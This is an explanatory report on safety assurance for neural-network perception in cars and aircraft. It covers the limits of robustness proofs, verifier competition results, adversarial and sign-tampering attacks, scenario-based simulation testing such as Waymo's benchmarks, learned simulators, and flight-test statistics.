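Suppose the image is in colour and 1,000 pixels square, so it consists of three million numbers, each from 0 to 255. If ε is two steps, a value of 120 may become anything from 118 to 122, which nobody would notice. With five choices for each number, a proof covers 5^3,000,000 possible images, a figure with about two million digits.

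Researchers became interested in this property because of adversarial inputs, in which millions of tiny changes can add up to a large effect. Suppose a network computes its "runway" score by scaling the three million numbers to run from 0 to 1, multiplying each by a weight of +0.001 or −0.001, and adding up the results. Changing every number by two steps in a random direction typically moves the score by about 0.014, because the changes mostly cancel out. If an attacker chooses each direction according to the sign of the weight, the score moves by about 23.5, roughly 1,700 times as far. Real networks are more complicated, but random tests can miss their adversarial inputs for the same reason.

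### How much credit proofs receive

EASA's Issue 02 describes formal methods as promising for adverse conditions, but only around individual inputs. Its stability objective covers the whole ODD, so proofs around a few hundred images would meet only a small part of it. EASA gives formal methods a larger role in checking the conversion to the flight computer, but even there it lists other options, such as analysing the implementation and rerunning the same test set.

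EASA's newer texts, NPA 2025-07 and Issue 03, are still proposals, so Issue 02 remains the best guide to what an applicant can expect.

For cars, the final draft of ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), has a clause on verification and validation. Its headings include component testing, virtual and physical testing, and safety validation, but none mentions proofs. This is fairly weak evidence that proofs play a smaller role, since the testing methods could include formal ones. Hawkins' road-sign example for the same standard used a tool that combines testing with formal verification.

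The company designs described earlier also rely little on proofs about networks. Mobileye's proof about following distance assumes that the perception system has detected the car ahead, and SMIRK's developers relied on test results for their network. Companies keep most of their detailed safety evidence confidential, so some may use robustness proofs without outsiders knowing. But none of the rules described so far gives a company a higher assurance level for providing a robustness proof.

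### Fog is not a small change

The usual proofs allow only tiny changes to each pixel, and a simple model shows how far fog exceeds them:

new brightness = t × old brightness + (1 − t) × brightness of the fog

Here t is the fraction of light that gets through. Suppose the tarmac has a brightness of 40 and the fog 200. If t is 0.5, the tarmac appears at 120, a change of 80 steps. To keep the change within two steps, t must be at least 0.9875. For a runway one kilometre away, that requires visibility of about 240 km, where visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which 5% of an object's contrast remains. Even a limit of eight steps requires nearly 60 km. A proof with either limit would therefore cover only very clear air.

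Increasing ε doesn't solve this. If the runway has a brightness of 180 and the grass around it 100, an ε of 40 lets both become 140. The permitted images then include a plain grey picture with no visible runway, and a network that passed the proof would have to report a runway there.

Durand and colleagues make a similar point about brightness, saturation and scale. They accept that noise in individual pixels can represent realistic sensor errors, so these proofs are relevant to stability but much less so to weather. A new type of vehicle or a lane closed with cones differs even more from the original image, because it replaces whole groups of pixels.

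The networks that researchers use to compare verifiers provide some evidence of this. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the latest round of the field's yearly contest. One network in the contest recognises 96% of German traffic signs correctly, but only 88% of Belgian and 82% of Chinese ones, even though the developers had already removed the kinds of sign that Germany doesn't have. The contest's proofs for this network concern small changes to three German images, so nobody could have predicted the drop from them.

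Engineers can instead describe the change they care about. With the fog formula, a verifier can vary t from 1 to 0.5 and keep everything else fixed, so the proof covers a range of fog densities with one variable instead of three million. Some VNN-COMP tasks use this idea for camera movement, or use a second network to generate distorted images.

The proof then applies to real conditions only to the extent that the description matches them. The fog formula, for example, assumes uniform fog and leaves out halos around lights and water on the lens. Durand and colleagues add that methods of this kind either change how engineers train the network or need a full model of how images form, which may be impractical. These methods still seem a better choice than larger pixel changes, because engineers can compare the formula with photographs of real fog and measure its error.

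### The missing definition of a pedestrian

A verifier needs a set of inputs and a condition on the output, both expressed in numbers. For aircraft collision avoidance, an engineer can write "an intruder straight ahead and approaching" as a few inequalities. For a car, the natural requirement is that the network detects a pedestrian in every image that contains one. To specify this, an engineer would need a formula that determines whether an image contains a pedestrian, the same simple test that runtime monitors lack.

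Local robustness avoids this problem by starting from an image that a person has labelled. The network must give the same label to every image within a distance ε of that one, so nobody needs a general definition. This requirement doesn't cover images farther away, and it assumes that the person's label is correct.

Gariel and colleagues, whose company Xwing worked on autonomous aircraft, consider it difficult or impossible to specify formally that a network performs well in all weather. They mention an earlier project that fully verified a vision network, but the verification needed a complete model of the world and of how the images formed. This might be feasible for a camera in a factory, where engineers control the lighting and the objects, but they consider it impractical for spotting other aircraft.

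Engineers can still specify some properties of a correct output. For example, a runway finder should never output a negative distance, and the near end of the runway should appear lower in a level image than the far end. A verifier could try to prove that the network meets both conditions for a large set of images. But a network can meet them while mistaking a motorway for a runway, and a few lines of conventional code can check both conditions on every output in flight. The proof would add little unless the system had no safe way to respond to a failed check.

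### One image at a time

A proof for one video frame doesn't cover the next. As an aircraft approaches a runway, the runway's edges move across the image. A pixel that showed runway in one frame may show grass in the next, and in the example above this changes the pixel's brightness by 80 steps.

One set of VNN-COMP tasks deals with camera movement directly, using images of 32 by 56 pixels. Some of these tasks allow as little as 0.01 mm of movement in either direction. An aircraft on approach travels one metre in about a seventieth of a second. Covering that metre would take 50,000 proofs at 0.02 mm each, even if the height, angle and lighting stayed the same.

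Gariel and colleagues would prefer global robustness, which applies the same condition around every possible input. No useful classifier can strictly satisfy it. If a picture of a runway is gradually changed into one of a motorway, the label has to switch somewhere, and the images on either side of the switch are almost identical. Katz and colleagues use a more workable definition, which replaces the yes-or-no condition with the probability that two nearby images get similar confidence scores for a given label.

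A company could also choose test images at random and report how many the verifier can prove stable. If the verifier succeeds on all of 3,000 independent images, the company can be 95% confident that it would succeed on at least 99.9% of images chosen the same way. This is better evidence of stability than testing a few random disturbances of each image. But the 99.9% is still a statistical estimate and is no more reliable than the choice of test images.

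### How far the tools lag behind

Researchers often measure progress by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. Ladner and colleagues give recent results for networks trained specifically to be provably robust. The verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, won the contest in 2025 and 2026 and had up to 1,000 seconds per image.

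| Images and permitted change | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Verifier out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
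| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

CIFAR-10 consists of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, such as cars, ships and frogs. Good ordinary networks label more than 95% of them correctly. The networks with guarantees against eight-step changes label fewer than 60% correctly, even when the images are undisturbed. A safety engineer would rarely accept such a loss of accuracy in return for a guarantee about tiny disturbances. The figures don't transfer directly to recognizing runways or pedestrians, which involves different tasks and much larger images, but the trade-off probably applies there too.

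More computing time would help only a little. Even if every timeout for the first network had ended in a proof, its certified accuracy would have risen to only about 73%. The wider network for two-step changes is slightly more accurate, but the verifier proved fewer of its answers robust and ran out of time more than twice as often.

Some aviation papers describe the tools as more limited than they now are. In 2023, Durand and colleagues considered verifiers suitable only for small networks of the simplest kind. Levy and Perl put the limit for exact methods at a few thousand neurons. But the contest also includes VGG-16, an image-recognition network with 138 million weights. The tools can't necessarily solve all of its tasks, which range from changing one pixel to changing the whole image. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which also depends on how many inputs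 can change, by how much, and how many of the network's units could switch on or off as a result.

The contest's vision tasks are still much smaller than those in a vehicle. Its version of the object detector YOLO takes images 52 pixels square, and its developers replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one. The network passes if at least one of its boxes still identifies the object, even if that box is poorly placed. Two vision transformers, a type of network now common in image processing, have only two or three layers and label about 60% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. A benchmark named after Collins Aerospace, an avionics supplier, may have the most realistic image size, at 1.2 million input numbers. It has six tasks and a total time limit of six hours.

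*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists the same sizes for the transformers, VGG-16 and the Collins Aerospace benchmark. The organisers reuse many tasks, so this doesn't show that the tools have stopped improving. The number of ranked tools rose from seven to thirteen in a year. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, was a new tool that two developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. If AI makes verifiers much easier to build, the tools could improve quickly, though the number of cases to check can still grow exponentially.

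Verifiers can also give wrong answers. The contest deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and awards 10 for a correct one, and it includes problems with known answers to catch mistakes. One entrant, SobolBox, sometimes reports that a property holds after only sampling the network's outputs. Its developer acknowledges that this is not a sound proof.

Rounding causes a subtler problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the computer running the network rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues explain that under the contest's earlier rules, a proof and a counterexample for the same property could in principle both have counted as correct. The organisers tightened the rules in 2026, but results very close to a boundary can still depend on the software that runs the network. An aircraft maker would have to account for rounding on its own flight computer before relying on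 a proof.

### Stable errors and harmless ones

A robustness proof, like a stability test, can succeed when the network's answer is wrong. For example, a network may miss someone in a wheelchair and keep missing them under every image change the proof covers. Tracking software can't correct an error that persists from frame to frame.

Certified accuracy largely deals with this objection, because it counts only images that the network labels correctly. But it can reveal that the network misses a person in a wheelchair only if the test set includes such a person, labelled as a pedestrian. An ordinary test on the same images would also reveal the miss, without a proof.

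Conversely, a proof can fail because of an error that doesn't matter. If a car fails to brake only when it misses ten frames in a row, a disturbance that spoils one frame is harmless. Katz and colleagues also point out that aviation rules allow very rare failures, while the formula for local robustness allows none. One bad image among trillions of possible disturbed images makes the proof fail, even if the sensor is very unlikely to produce it.

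A system-level requirement could make proofs easier here. If a verifier proves that the network detects the pedestrian in even one of ten recorded frames, no disturbance within the limit can make it miss all ten. For the first network in the table, about a third of images lack a proof. If missing proofs were independent from frame to frame, only about one ten-frame sequence in 50,000 would have no proven frame. In practice they would cluster, as other errors do, so the team would have to measure the rate on real sequences. But the proof would relate to braking, unlike a separate score for each frame.

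### Deliberate attacks

Attackers choose their changes, so the argument that random noise rarely causes an error doesn't apply to them. Gariel and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers made a network misread a real stop sign by altering the sign. They consider a similar attack on their own application impossible, because nobody could systematically change large parts of what an aircraft's camera sees in open airspace. Durand and colleagues think such interference is also unlikely at an airport. Both arguments are plausible for changes to the whole scene, but a runway marking or an airport sign is a smaller target, and road signs are even easier to reach.

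A robustness proof with a small ε covers only slight changes to each pixel, so it wouldn't cover a road sign altered with stickers, which change some pixels a great deal. To make slight changes across a whole image, an attacker would probably need access to the camera's data, and could then do worse things. Ordinary computer security is the more important defence against that. A proof could instead cover any change within a small patch of the image, which would be closer to the real threat, but it would have to hold for every position of the patch.

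The rest of the system also affects whether an attack succeeds. In 2025, Wang and colleagues studied attacks on commercial traffic-sign recognition and found that the systems' memory changed the attacks' effect. For illustration, suppose a car's camera captures a sign in 20 frames, recognition in each frame is independent, and the car remembers any sign it has recognised once. An alteration that hides the sign in 90% of frames hides it in all 20 only about 12% of the time. Memory can also make an attack more likely to succeed. If an object looks like a false sign in 5% of frames, the car will recognise and remember that sign about 64% of the time.

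The same network can therefore be safer against one kind of attack and more exposed to another, depending on a few lines of tracking software. A company that tested or formally verified only the network would miss both effects. Proofs can still help with security by ruling out attacks that random testing would never find, as long as they cover the changes an attacker can make.

### Where proofs are worth having

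EASA and Collins Aerospace examined formal methods for learned components in a joint report, ForMuLA. Collins has supplied VNN-COMP with three small networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part, such as a bearing or a pump, will last. The networks take 400 to 800 sensor readings as input and have at most 262,000 weights.

These networks suit formal verification much better than a camera network does because engineers can state meaningful requirements for them. One requirement is that the estimated remaining life should not increase when a reading that indicates wear goes up and everything else stays the same. Another gives a range for the estimate when the readings are within stated limits. The contest includes both kinds, as well as robustness tasks that change 2 to 16 readings by 5% to 40%. Changes that large could represent a real sensor fault, but the robustness and wear properties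 apply only around chosen examples.

Another good use is checking that conversion for the flight computer has preserved the network's behaviour. Let N be the original network and M the converted one. The team wants to prove that, for every input in a stated set:

|N(x) − M(x)| ≤ τ

Here τ is the agreed tolerance. Nobody has to define a runway, because the original network's output is the expected answer. The specification language the contest introduced in 2026 can describe properties of several networks together, which its previous version could not. The main difficulty is network size, as it was for the bound on rounding error that Geyer and colleagues calculated.

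Keeping the converted network's scores within a small tolerance of the original's may still not be enough. If the threshold for reporting a runway is 0.5, and the original network scores it 0.5003 but the converted one scores it 0.4998, the runway is no longer reported, despite a difference of only 0.0005. The team therefore has to check what happens near the threshold, or show that the tracking software can tolerate the change.

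Researchers have also begun to verify object detectors that locate runways, which requires limits on the bounding box's position as well as its label. Suppose the correct box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and a verifier proves that each edge stays within two pixels of its correct position. In the worst case, the box shrinks to 96 by 46 pixels, so the overlap is at least 88%. For a distant runway only seven pixels wide, the same limit allows a width of three pixels, and the overlap could fall below 43%. Because a fixed two-pixel limit is of little use far from the runway, the requirement has to depend on distance.

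Companies that want to use such proofs can refer to ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. A common method makes results easier to compare and review, but engineers still have to determine from the hazard analysis how much robustness a particular vehicle needs.

### Proofs about the whole loop

VNN-COMP tests what a network outputs for a given set of inputs. Sasaki (2026) describes a related competition on closed-loop systems, where the output moves the vehicle and so affects the next input. Closed-loop results are closer to what a safety engineer needs, because a small steering error may shrink over time or grow until the vehicle leaves the road.

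One way to verify a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera is to join it to a second network that generates the camera's images. The combined network in VNN-COMP has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent the surroundings. The verifier checks that the steering command stays close to a simple linear formula in each region of the input space. Engineers could then use the formula to study how the aircraft moves. The proof covers only images that the image-generating network can produce, so it doesn't cover an unexpected vehicle on the taxiway, for example.

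Păsăreanu and colleagues did a closed-loop analysis of TaxiNet, a network for the same task. In this kind of analysis, engineers can replace the camera and the network with measured error rates and calculate what happens to the aircraft, without having to prove anything about individual images.

Suppose the aircraft is either near the centre line or near the edge, and the network makes one decision each second. Near the centre, 1% of its decisions are errors that take the aircraft to the edge. At the edge, 5% are errors that take it off the taxiway, and the rest steer it back to the centre. The probability of leaving the taxiway within a minute is then about 3%. If the first error is usually due to glare that lasts, the error rate at the edge might be 50%, which would raise the probability to about 25%.

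The calculation is exact for this simple model, but the error rates have to come from tests. The team also has to include anything that makes errors persist, or the answer may be precise but far too low. For most camera systems, this seems a better use of formal methods than proving that single images are robust. It gives a result about the vehicle, tolerates some errors by the network, and shows which errors matter most.

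### What would give proofs a larger role

Companies can currently use proofs to check requirements on small networks, to find inputs that cause errors, and sometimes to check a conversion. For a large camera network, better tools alone wouldn't make proofs the main evidence, because engineers would still need a useful property to prove.

More realistic descriptions of image changes would probably do the most to make robustness proofs useful. For example, a team could compare a formula for simulating fog with real photographs and find that its brightness values are usually within ten steps of the true ones. The team could then try to prove that the network works for every fog density in a range, even when each pixel's brightness changes by up to ten more steps. The proof would cover conditions that occur in service, and the comparison with photographs would show how far to trust it.

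Regulators would also need a way to check the proofs. A verifier could output each proof in a form that a much simpler program can check, so an inspector would not have to trust the verifier. This would matter even more if AI agents write the verifiers. Standards could then allow such a proof to replace some of the stability tests, or reduce the testing needed after a conversion. Unless standards allow this, a company has little reason to accept a less accurate network or use weeks of computing time on a proof.

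Even then, a proof would cover only the changes someone thought to describe. An object missing from the requirements and the data would be missing from the proof too, so the company would still have to test the whole vehicle in conditions its engineers did not choose.

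## Testing the whole system in simulation, on tracks and in flight

A car can hit a pedestrian even if its network detected them, for example because the planning software predicted that the person would stop. Engineers therefore test the complete vehicle and judge it by whether it crashes and how hard. Doing this only on public roads would take too long. If a child runs out in front of a car once in a million miles, a fleet that drives a million miles a month gives engineers about one chance a month to see how the software responds. A simulator can run the same event thousands of times overnight.

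### From a crash report to a test result

A scenario is a short piece of traffic in which each road user has a starting position and a movement, such as a child running out from behind a parked van. Engineers collect scenarios from crash reports, driving logs and hazard analysis. Crash reports cover serious events but seldom give exact speeds and positions for the last few seconds before impact. Driving logs record speeds and positions precisely but contain very few crashes. Hazard analysis can add events that have not happened yet.

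The engineers then vary details such as the speeds of the car and the child, the gap between them, the light and the road surface. As with the operating conditions, there are far too many combinations to test, so most teams run only a selection.

A collision doesn't always count as a failure. If a child steps out five metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, even the hardest braking can't stop the car in time. The team therefore needs a benchmark for what a good driver would have achieved.

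To estimate a crash rate, the team also has to weight each result by how often the scenario occurs. Suppose another car cuts in closely once every 1,000 miles, and the test car collides in one of 10,000 simulated cut-ins. That makes one crash per 10 million miles. If a wrong-way driver appears once every 10 million miles and the test car collides half the time, that adds one crash per 20 million miles. Cut-ins therefore cause twice as many crashes as wrong-way drivers, even though the test car is 5,000 times less likely to collide in any one cut-in.

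### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo tested its cars before starting driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The tests cover emergencies someone else causes, such as a driver running a red light. Waymo uses other methods for sensor failures and crashes its own car might cause.

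The benchmark is NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), a computer model of a driver. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain that the model's response time, which is based on recordings of real drivers, depends on how quickly the danger becomes apparent. The model then brakes, reaching its maximum of 8.3 m/s² in just under 0.3 seconds, or brakes while swerving left or right. Waymo simulates all three manoeuvres and keeps the best result. This is a demanding benchmark for emergency reactions because real drivers have to choose one manoeuvre and sometimes look away.

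To build the scenarios, Waymo listed the ways different road users can come into conflict, then checked the list against US crash databases, recordings of ordinary drivers and its own logs. Crews staged many of the scenarios on a closed track and recorded the sensor data. Engineers could then change positions and speeds in simulation to make an event more dangerous than crews could safely stage. They generated artificial sensor data for events that were too dangerous or impractical for the track.

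Testing for San Francisco required new scenarios because Waymo's cars were 50 times as likely to meet crowds of more than 20 pedestrians there as in its suburban Arizona service area. The team added people breaking out of a crowd into the car's path, scooter riders suddenly leaving a crosswalk, and someone jumping from the back of a delivery truck.

The team also checked that the scenarios were neither too easy nor too hard to be informative. It ran the reference model with several response times and added scenarios to any group in which a slower response did not significantly change the number of collisions.

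The final set had over 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with pedestrians or cyclists. Waymo sorted them into 35 groups by type of conflict. To pass, its car had to have no more collisions and no more events with a high risk of serious injury than the reference model in each group. The car met these criteria, but Kusano and colleagues give no collision counts, so readers can't tell whether it passed easily or narrowly. Because the comparison uses totals, the car could pass while hitting someone the reference model would have avoided, if it did better in other scenarios. The scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur, so the result is not a crash rate.

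The collision count can also be misleading. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new software release had more collisions than the previous one. The old software braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new software braked harder and earlier. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious and accepted it. That was probably right, but someone had to look at individual runs to see it.

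Waymo also compared the scenario set with its road tests. It reviewed 419 events in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation without the takeover ended in a collision. The set didn't cover 106 of them (25%), including 46 in which a vehicle was leaving a parking space or driveway in an unusual way. The team added scenarios for the missing events, but such a large gap in a set based on crash databases and years of driving suggests that other gaps remained.

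These tests are only part of Waymo's release decision. *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before major changes, such as safety-relevant software updates or expansion to a new city.

### Fatal crashes in Chandler

Scanlon and colleagues used the same reference model on real crashes. Chandler, Arizona, had 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them, and its experts didn't know who would use the results or how. The team excluded some crashes, such as those involving heavy vehicles or roads outside Waymo's service, which left 72. It then replaced one vehicle at a time with Waymo's simulated car, which gave 91 simulations.

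In 52 of these, Waymo's car replaced the vehicle that had started the crash and avoided every crash. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a car that obeys speed limits and traffic lights doesn't repeat the original driver's mistake. In the other 39, it had to respond to someone else's mistake, and it avoided 32 crashes (82%). According to Waymo (2021), it avoided or reduced the severity of all the crashes except those in which another vehicle hit it from behind.

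Only 16 of the 39 simulations led to an emergency in which braking or swerving could help. Waymo's car avoided 12 of these crashes and the reference model avoided 10. Compared with the original crashes, the car reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and the model by 84%. A difference of two crashes could easily be luck, and Waymo (2022) presents the study mainly as a trial of the method. The model's result also suggests that a sober, attentive human could have prevented most of the serious injuries in these emergencies.

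### The speed at which an emergency begins

The reference model takes over only when the emergency begins, at the speed Waymo's car was already travelling. This is unfair to Waymo in one respect, because the comparison doesn't count in its favour the 20 Chandler crashes that its car avoided without any emergency manoeuvre. But because the model starts at the car's speed, the car can approach a hazard too fast and still outperform the model.

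On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old crossing the street in a school zone in Santa Monica, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo (2026) reported that the child had come out from behind a tall SUV and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. Using a model, Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

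If Waymo used the model in its usual form, the modelled human driver was also going 17 mph when the child appeared. NHTSA (2026) noted that it was school drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, so a careful driver might have been going more slowly. Braking distance depends on the square of speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about the same distance as stopping from 16 mph (√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16). With the same braking over the same distance, a car doing about 16 mph would have stopped just before reaching the child, although Waymo's rounded speeds make the exact margin uncertain.

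In June, Waymo (2026) announced a new model, ReD (Reference Driver), that can also slow down in anticipation of a hazard. ReD runs automatically, whereas with NIEON people have to mark by hand when the danger begins. Waymo now uses ReD to assess its cars.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind it. The simulated driver repeatedly predicts where another vehicle might go, at first expecting it to follow traffic rules. If the vehicle does something unexpected, evidence against the driver's current plan accumulates until it reaches a threshold, and the driver then chooses a new plan. The team adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. With the same settings, the model also reproduced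 how people responded to a car pulling out at a junction.

All three situations involve another vehicle, so they are weak evidence about how drivers respond to a child. A company that builds both the car and its benchmark also has a conflict of interest. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can at least check the model.

### Searching for rare failures

Kusano and colleagues prefer a fixed set of scenarios because it lets them compare one software release with the next. To estimate how often rare failures occur, or to find new ones, engineers need methods that concentrate on dangerous events.

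Importance sampling simulates dangerous events more often than they really occur and corrects for this. If p(x) is the real probability of an event x and q(x) is its probability in the simulation, each failure gets a weight of p(x)/q(x). The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

Suppose a pedestrian runs out at close range in one encounter in 10,000, and the car fails in 1% of those cases and never otherwise. The true failure rate is then one in a million. If the team simulates encounters as often as they occur in traffic, it needs about 100 million runs to estimate this rate with a standard error of 10% of its value. If it instead makes half the runs close-range cases and weights each failure by 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 to correct for the oversampling, it needs only about 20,000 runs for the same precision, or 5,000 times fewer.

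The reduction in testing depends on knowing which encounters are dangerous. Suppose the car also fails in one ordinary encounter in 100,000, perhaps because it doesn't recognise some unusual clothing. The team has run only about 10,000 ordinary encounters, so there is a 90% chance that it has seen none of these failures. It would then report a failure rate of one in a million, with a small margin of error, when the true rate is eleven times as high.

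Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way for a system to fail. A learning algorithm controls everything uncertain in the simulation, such as sensor noise and the movements of other aircraft. It gets a reward for causing a failure and loses points for using improbable events. If one route to a collision requires five independent events, each with a one-in-ten chance, its probability is one in 100,000. A route that requires a single one-in-a-thousand event is 100 times as likely, so it scores higher.

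In 2015, Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, the aircraft collision avoidance system. It found near mid-air collisions more efficiently than random simulation did, and those it found were more likely to occur. Researchers later looked for encounters in which ACAS X led to a near mid-air collision but the older TCAS did not. This comparison is useful when a new system replaces an old one, because the new system can be safer on average but more dangerous in some situations.

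The search produces a list of failures to investigate. It isn't a failure rate, because the same kind of collision may happen in many other ways. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, since the algorithm may have missed a failure or had no control over the factor that causes it.

### When to trust a simulator

All these methods can only be as good as the simulator. According to Connected Automated Driving, the January 2026 draft of the UN's global regulation required manufacturers to show that their simulators, track tests and road tests are credible.

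The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same scenario in simulation and in reality. Before each new driverless launch, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software. Kusano and colleagues require at least as many collisions in simulation as on the track. In most runs, the simulated car must also be level with or ahead of the real one at any moment, so that it has no more time to avoid the collision.

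This is a sensible way to make the simulator pessimistic, but a simulator could meet the first condition and still get individual scenarios wrong. For example, five scenarios could end in collisions in simulation and five different ones on the track. Even if all 70 outcomes matched, up to 4% of outcomes in similar scenarios could still differ, at 95% confidence. The track tests also need objects that the car can hit safely, so Waymo uses soft targets such as pedestrian and cyclist mannequins. Conflicts with other vehicles, which make up 52% of the scenarios, therefore get much less of this checking.

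Sensor data is usually harder to simulate than braking. A recording contains real noise and reflections, but only from where the car drove. If new software steers two metres to the left, the simulator has to estimate what the sensors would have detected from there. Fully artificial data avoids this limit but may leave out effects such as drops on a lens. Waymo's simulator models sensor noise, and it gives each software module a processing delay that the real module exceeds only 5% of the time.

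Repeatability is easier to check. Waymo ran its evaluation about ten times with the same software, and the number of collisions in each scenario group usually varied between runs by no more than 1.5% of the scenarios in that group. Even this small variation could change the result of a close comparison with the reference model.

### Simulators that are themselves networks

A learned simulator, often called a world model, is a neural network that generates the next few seconds of sensor data from the current scene and the car's planned path. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced one that produces both camera and lidar data. Engineers can use it to change the simulated weather, send the car along a different route or add something unusual, such as an elephant. This could help them test conditions that no fleet has recorded, but Waymo's announcement gives no figures for how often simulated outcomes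 match real ones.

In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) propose five levels of evidence for such simulators. At the first level, the video only has to look realistic. The second requires the simulated car to follow the commands it receives, and the third requires the developer to state the conditions and the length of time for which the simulation is valid. At the fourth, engineers must be able to tell whether the simulator or the driving software caused a failure. At the fifth, results in simulation must predict results in reality.

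They measured parts of the first three levels for two public models:

| Measure | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video (FVD score, lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Simulated manoeuvres that matched the command | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest tested period with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

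Vista produced slightly more realistic video but was much worse at following commands. Neither model stayed accurate long enough to simulate an ordinary stop, which takes about 3.5 seconds from 50 km/h when braking at 4 m/s².

Training data causes a more dangerous problem. Driving datasets contain very few crashes, so a model trained on them learns to predict that dangerous situations nearly always end well. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (November 2026) tested this with 100 dashcam recordings of real crashes. Starting half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in only 9% of cases and another model, GEM, in 12%. In the generated videos, the simulated car often slowed down against its instructions, and sometimes the other vehicle vanished. A company that measured its crash rate in such a simulator could underestimate it about tenfold.

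The team then trained a new model on crash videos as well as routine driving. This model generated a collision in 86% of the same cases, but it also produced false collisions in 8% of harmless dashcam clips and in no more than 1% of clips from a standard driving dataset. When real collisions are rare, even a 1% rate could produce far more false collisions than real ones, as with the false alarms of an input monitor.

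Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, likewise found that dangerous-looking events from learned simulators can be either real failures of the driving software or faults of the simulation, so engineers have to check these events before counting them. Learned simulators already look useful for suggesting scenarios to reproduce on a track, but none of these results justifies using one to estimate a crash rate.

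### Rigs and flight tests

Aircraft engineers usually test the real flight computer on the ground before flying it. In a hardware-in-the-loop rig, a simulator calculates the aircraft's motion and sends sensor data to the computer, whose commands then move the simulated aircraft. Engineers can disconnect a camera or overload the processor just before touchdown without endangering anyone. If the rig feeds images directly into the computer, it doesn't test the lens or the camera's exposure control. Pointing the real camera at a screen tests both, but a screen can't reproduce the brightness of low sun.

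A rig also runs in real time. Kusano and colleagues left rigs out of their collision tests because using them would have made the tests slower and more expensive without making the sensor data realistic. Waymo uses rigs to check its hardware instead.

Flight tests provide real light, vibration and weather, but few landings. The team testing Daedalean's runway finder in Florida flew eighteen approaches. Airbus' much larger ATTOL project, which ended in 2020, collected video on about 450 flights and tested camera-based automatic flight on six more, each with five take-offs and landings. The project also covered taxiing.

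A team measures the camera system's errors by comparing its position estimates with a more accurate source, such as satellite positioning corrected by a ground station. An error of 0.1° in direction amounts to about five metres at a distance of three kilometres, but only half a metre at 300 metres. The average error over the whole approach would therefore be a poor measure of the error at landing.

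Thirty landings are far too few to show that an automatic landing system meets FAA guidance for very poor visibility. The guidance allows the outer wheels to touch down more than 70 feet (21 metres) from the centreline at most once in a million landings. Confirming that rate by counting would take about three million landings without a miss, and a single rig running one landing every two minutes would need over eleven years. Engineers therefore estimate the rate with a faster simulation, which they check against flight tests.

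Suppose 30 test landings have a standard deviation of three metres from the centreline, and the outer wheels are five metres from the middle of the aircraft. The aircraft can then be about 16 metres off the centreline before a wheel crosses the limit. If the errors follow a normal curve, a wheel will cross it about once in ten million landings. But with only 30 landings, the true standard deviation could still be four metres, and a wheel would then cross the limit about once in 16,000 landings.

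A camera system's errors may not follow a normal curve. If glare pushes one landing in 10,000 sideways by 20 metres, the standard deviation rises only from 3 metres to 3.01, but the aircraft crosses the limit 100 times as often as allowed. If the number of flights is limited, it is probably best to use them to try the conditions in which the simulation performs worst, such as low sun on a wet runway, though the team may have to wait weeks for that weather.

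### How a vehicle can pass and still be unsafe

Developers correct the failures they find, so a car's score on an unchanging set of scenarios improves faster than its driving does. Suppose a car collides in 1% of the scenarios its developers have worked on and in 10% of unfamiliar ones. If a quarter of real emergencies are unfamiliar, as in Waymo's review of its road tests, the car will collide in 3.25% of real emergencies. The company can reduce this gap between score and performance by keeping some scenarios hidden from developers and replacing them regularly, as with a test set of images.

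Recorded road users cause a different error because they don't react to the new software. For example, a pedestrian in a recording may start to cross, see the car slowing and walk on. If the new software doesn't slow down, a real pedestrian might jump back, but the recorded one still walks into the car's path. Conversely, if the recorded pedestrian stopped because the original car sounded its horn, the new software can pass without sounding it.

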